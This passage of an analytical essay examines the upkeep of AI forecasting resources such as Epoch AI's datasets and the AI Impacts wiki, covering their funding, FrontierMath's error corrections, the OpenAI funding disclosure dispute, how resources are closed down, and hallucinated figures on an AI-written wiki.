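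Researchers could run such a comparison by giving the data to a random half of a group of forecasters, asking everyone the same questions about the following year, and scoring the answers. Choosing the questions would be difficult because researchers would have to use Epoch's own figures to settle many of the obvious ones, such as the highest ECI score or the number of AI chips sold. The group with the data might then score better partly because it had learned how Epoch measures things.

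Wide use of one source also makes forecasts less independent than they look. Both threshold forecasts rest on the same table of models. The AI Futures Project and Coefficient Giving both used inputs from Epoch in their work on timelines. Even the AI Impacts estimate of computing capacity, which looks like an outside check on Epoch, uses a trend in computing speed per dollar that Epoch published in 2022. Averaging these forecasts won't remove an error they all share, and their agreement makes the wrong number look more reliable.

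When two forecasts use the same data and still disagree, the cause is probably in their assumptions, so sharing a source makes the disagreement easier to resolve. To catch errors in the data itself, someone has to measure the same thing another way. AI Impacts suggests estimating computing capacity from how many chips the world's factories can make, which would not depend on the sales figures that both existing estimates use.

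## What does upkeep cost, and what happens when it stops?

Updates to a living page can stop without any announcement. AI Impacts' *Recent Changes*, the wiki's log of edits, lists only one edit from a named account after December 2024 in the copy saved on 29 October 2026. Katja Grace made that edit on 29 July 2025, adding 123 bytes to the page about the group's 2023 survey of AI researchers. The log seems to show only each page's latest change, so it may omit earlier edits to the same few pages.

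AI Impacts had reported 2,778 responses to the survey, and Grace added in the edit that this counted everyone who answered at least one question. Readers need to know that to compare the 15 percent response rate with another survey's.

Three more entries date from October 2026, but the wiki's software marks them as external edits, and they come from the server's own address. This usually means a file changed on the server without anyone using the wiki's editor, so the entries may reflect technical work rather than research. One created a page about a model aircraft, another changed no text, and the third removed a page on how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in chess. The log doesn't include a reason for the removal.

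The page on the capabilities of state-of-the-art AI shows more clearly what readers lose when updates stop. It is presented as a list of what current systems can do, with a last-updated date of 24 January 2024. In December 2024 Harlan Stewart added a note listing ten things to include "if someone wants to update it at some point", among them OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, the video generator Sora and progress in mathematics. The note is a comment in the page's source text, so ordinary visitors don't see it. They do see the date, and "2024" in the title, so they can tell that the list may be out of date. Neglect does much less harm to the page on how efficiently butterflies fly, because that subject changes slowly.

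### Money at AI Impacts

AI Impacts had about $662,000 in December 2022, which Stewart and Grace expected to last five to eight months. That implies spending of $1 million to $1.6 million a year for a staff of seven. The wiki accounted for only part of this, since the same people also ran surveys and an internship programme and wrote blog posts. AI Impacts was seeking another $395,000 to $895,000 to cover 2023.

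In its newsletter for July to October 2023, AI Impacts (2023) reported grants of $179,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* describes the institute's grant as general support. At the previous year's rate of spending, the two grants together would have lasted three or four months. AI Impacts was still seeking money for 2024.

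A larger grant funded the expert survey. The newsletter listed it as $150,000, but Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives $345,000, a figure the foundation updated in March 2024. The survey offered each participant $50, so the rewards alone could have cost up to $139,000.

These records don't show why editing slowed. A shortage of money would fit the dates, but so would staff leaving or choosing other projects. The wiki was still gaining new material in August 2024.

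### What Epoch's budget does and doesn't reveal

Epoch has far more money. Epoch AI reports that it spent $5 million in 2025, 70 percent more than the year before, and had 21 full-time staff. Dividing that sum by the number of datasets would overstate what each one costs, because the same budget paid for 40 newsletter issues, 14 reports and papers, a podcast, a mathematics benchmark and an economic model of automation.

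Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $2.74 million grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a "Public Data Center Tracker", which is the closest figure to a price for one dataset. The list doesn't give the period the grant covers, so it can't be converted to an annual cost. It also doesn't separate upkeep from expansion, and two months earlier Epoch had said that larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, gave $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025 for tracking biological AI models, but following a field may involve much more than data entry.

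In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $22.7 million in general support. That would last about four and a half years at the 2025 rate of spending. If spending kept growing by 70 percent a year and Epoch had no other income, the money would run out in the first half of 2028.

Even with this much money, Epoch AI has to choose what to maintain. For 2026, it planned to prioritize frontier AI in its databases of models and hardware, with "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This is reasonable, since most users want to know about the leading models. But it directs effort to the models whose developers disclose the least, and does little to fill gaps in the data on less advanced models.

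### The cost of being wrong

Adding an entry often takes less work than correcting one, because a correction can affect every earlier result. Epoch's benchmark scores are the best-documented example.

Epoch AI launched its benchmarking hub in November 2024 and replaced the process behind it three months later. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes the new system, which stores the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question, and links each run to the exact version of the code. Epoch also runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because a model's answers vary from run to run. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch's average was 55 percent, while the developer had reported 65 percent. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in test settings. For benchmarks that are too expensive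 to run itself, it collects other people's results.

Keeping models' answers lets a benchmark's maintainers correct some errors without running the models again. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the program that marked the answers, so Epoch only had to mark the old solutions again. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10 percent. The private set had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

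Much bigger corrections followed. Epoch had originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath's problems had errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, after a human review, and the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

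| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The true error rate was six times the estimate. Bogaart and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed similar but all scores rose, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. A forecaster using the old scores would have ranked the models about right but underestimated how close they were to solving every problem. In the analysis that gave the 7 percent figure, Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70 percent of the problems, even with many attempts. Some of the other 30 percent were probably faulty problems that no model could have got right.

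Rescoring is expensive because a model may use up to a million tokens on each problem, so a full run on the 326 private problems could take 326 million tokens per model. Epoch began by rescoring some notable models, according to its posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A chart of progress over several years must then leave out some older models or mix two versions of the test.

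Corrections also don't reach copies. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), in a snapshot from 17 April, still has the old scores and describes a test of 300 problems. Snapshots are meant to preserve old data, but a reader who finds this one through a search engine could easily think the scores are current. Epoch keeps its own old results on a separate page with "old" in the title.

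### One large funder and some awkward clients

Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also recommended the survey grant to AI Impacts. Tallinn has given to both groups. If these few donors lost interest in AI forecasting, both of the field's main reference works would be at risk at the same time.

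Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's figures in its own grantmaking, so it has good reason to want them accurate. It is more likely to influence which subjects Epoch tracks than the figures themselves.

Epoch appears to earn little from paid work. It doesn't publish what clients pay, but it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year total nearly $10 million. If both figures cover the same dates, commissioned work and smaller gifts together brought in only about $350,000. Yet its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it evaluates, and one of these contracts hurt its reputation more than its dependence on a single donor has.

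Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch would use their work. By late January, Fortune had covered the criticism of OpenAI in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025).

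Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, but the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

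The secrecy was wrong whether or not it affected any score, because people contributed work without knowing who would get it. Whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage is harder to settle. It had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but a company can also benefit from using a test to compare versions of a model during development, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have the problems.

Later results give some evidence on whether having the solutions gave OpenAI's models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of those whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Tiers 1–3 had only 53 held-out problems, which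 is enough to detect a large advantage but probably not one of a few percentage points.

When Epoch reports such scores, it now discloses which problems and solutions OpenAI can see. Its funding page lists donors who gave at least $70,000 and most clients who paid at least $30,000. Epoch also commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a modest financial interest in the industry it measures.

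Epoch AI's record since the dispute is some evidence that the rules work. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement. It published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent and disclosed that 8 of the 48 attempts had run into technical errors. The 2026 audit is more concerning because Epoch lists it among its work for OpenAI, which owns most of the problems. OpenAI therefore apparently helped pay to correct them, although this time Epoch disclosed the arrangement.

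### Closing a resource properly

Many resources go out of date or close when upkeep stops. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, launched a page measuring AI progress in 2017 and later stopped updating it. Readers can still find an abandoned page, but they may not realise that it's out of date. In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, a site that linked AI papers to their code and kept tables of the best benchmark results. Copies of the data survive, but Meta redirected the site's address, so links to individual tables no longer lead to them.

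The Python Wiki, a reference site for users of the Python programming language, is an example of a better way to stop. Its maintainers are archiving it because few people use it and serving it takes resources, mostly to supply bots and AI companies. A wiki takes resources to run even when nobody edits it. The maintainers are keeping the pages as they stood, with a notice that explains the decision, links to the main Python site for current information, and gives an address for essential changes.

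Medical researchers plan in advance for the end of a living systematic review, a structured summary of all the studies on a question that its authors update as new studies appear. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, asks authors to decide beforehand how often they will search for new studies. It recommends the format only while the question matters for decisions, the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer. By that standard, AI Impacts could mark its page on flight efficiency as finished, but not its page on what AI can do.

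### Can AI do the upkeep?

Having a language model write the pages is the cheapest option, and the Longterm Wiki, an experimental site about AI and its risks, has tried it. In March 2026 the site's dashboard flagged 159 of its 676 pages (24 percent) as at high risk of hallucination, meaning the model may have made things up. The 24 percent is the share of pages flagged, not a measured error rate.

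Its entry on Epoch has two such errors. The page gives Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant as $1.1 million, while the Longterm Wiki data behind the same entry gives $4.1 million for that year. Epoch itself lists $8.5 million in general support. The $4.1 million matches a grant from April 2024, so the model seems to have attached the wrong year to a real figure. Nothing on Epoch's list matches the $1.1 million. A human editor could have corrected both figures in a few minutes from Epoch's public list, but a reader has no reason to suspect them because invented grants look the same as real ones on the page.

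AI has done better at checking. The AI review of FrontierMath found problems that Epoch's original checks had missed, and Epoch released the corrected version a month after announcing the first results. Humans reviewed the problems before Epoch changed any scores. This arrangement suits AI because a false alarm takes some of an expert's time, while a wrong figure on a published page can mislead readers for years.

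The same approach could help a neglected wiki. A current model could draft all ten additions in Stewart's hidden note in minutes and link each claim to a source, but someone at AI Impacts would still have to check them.
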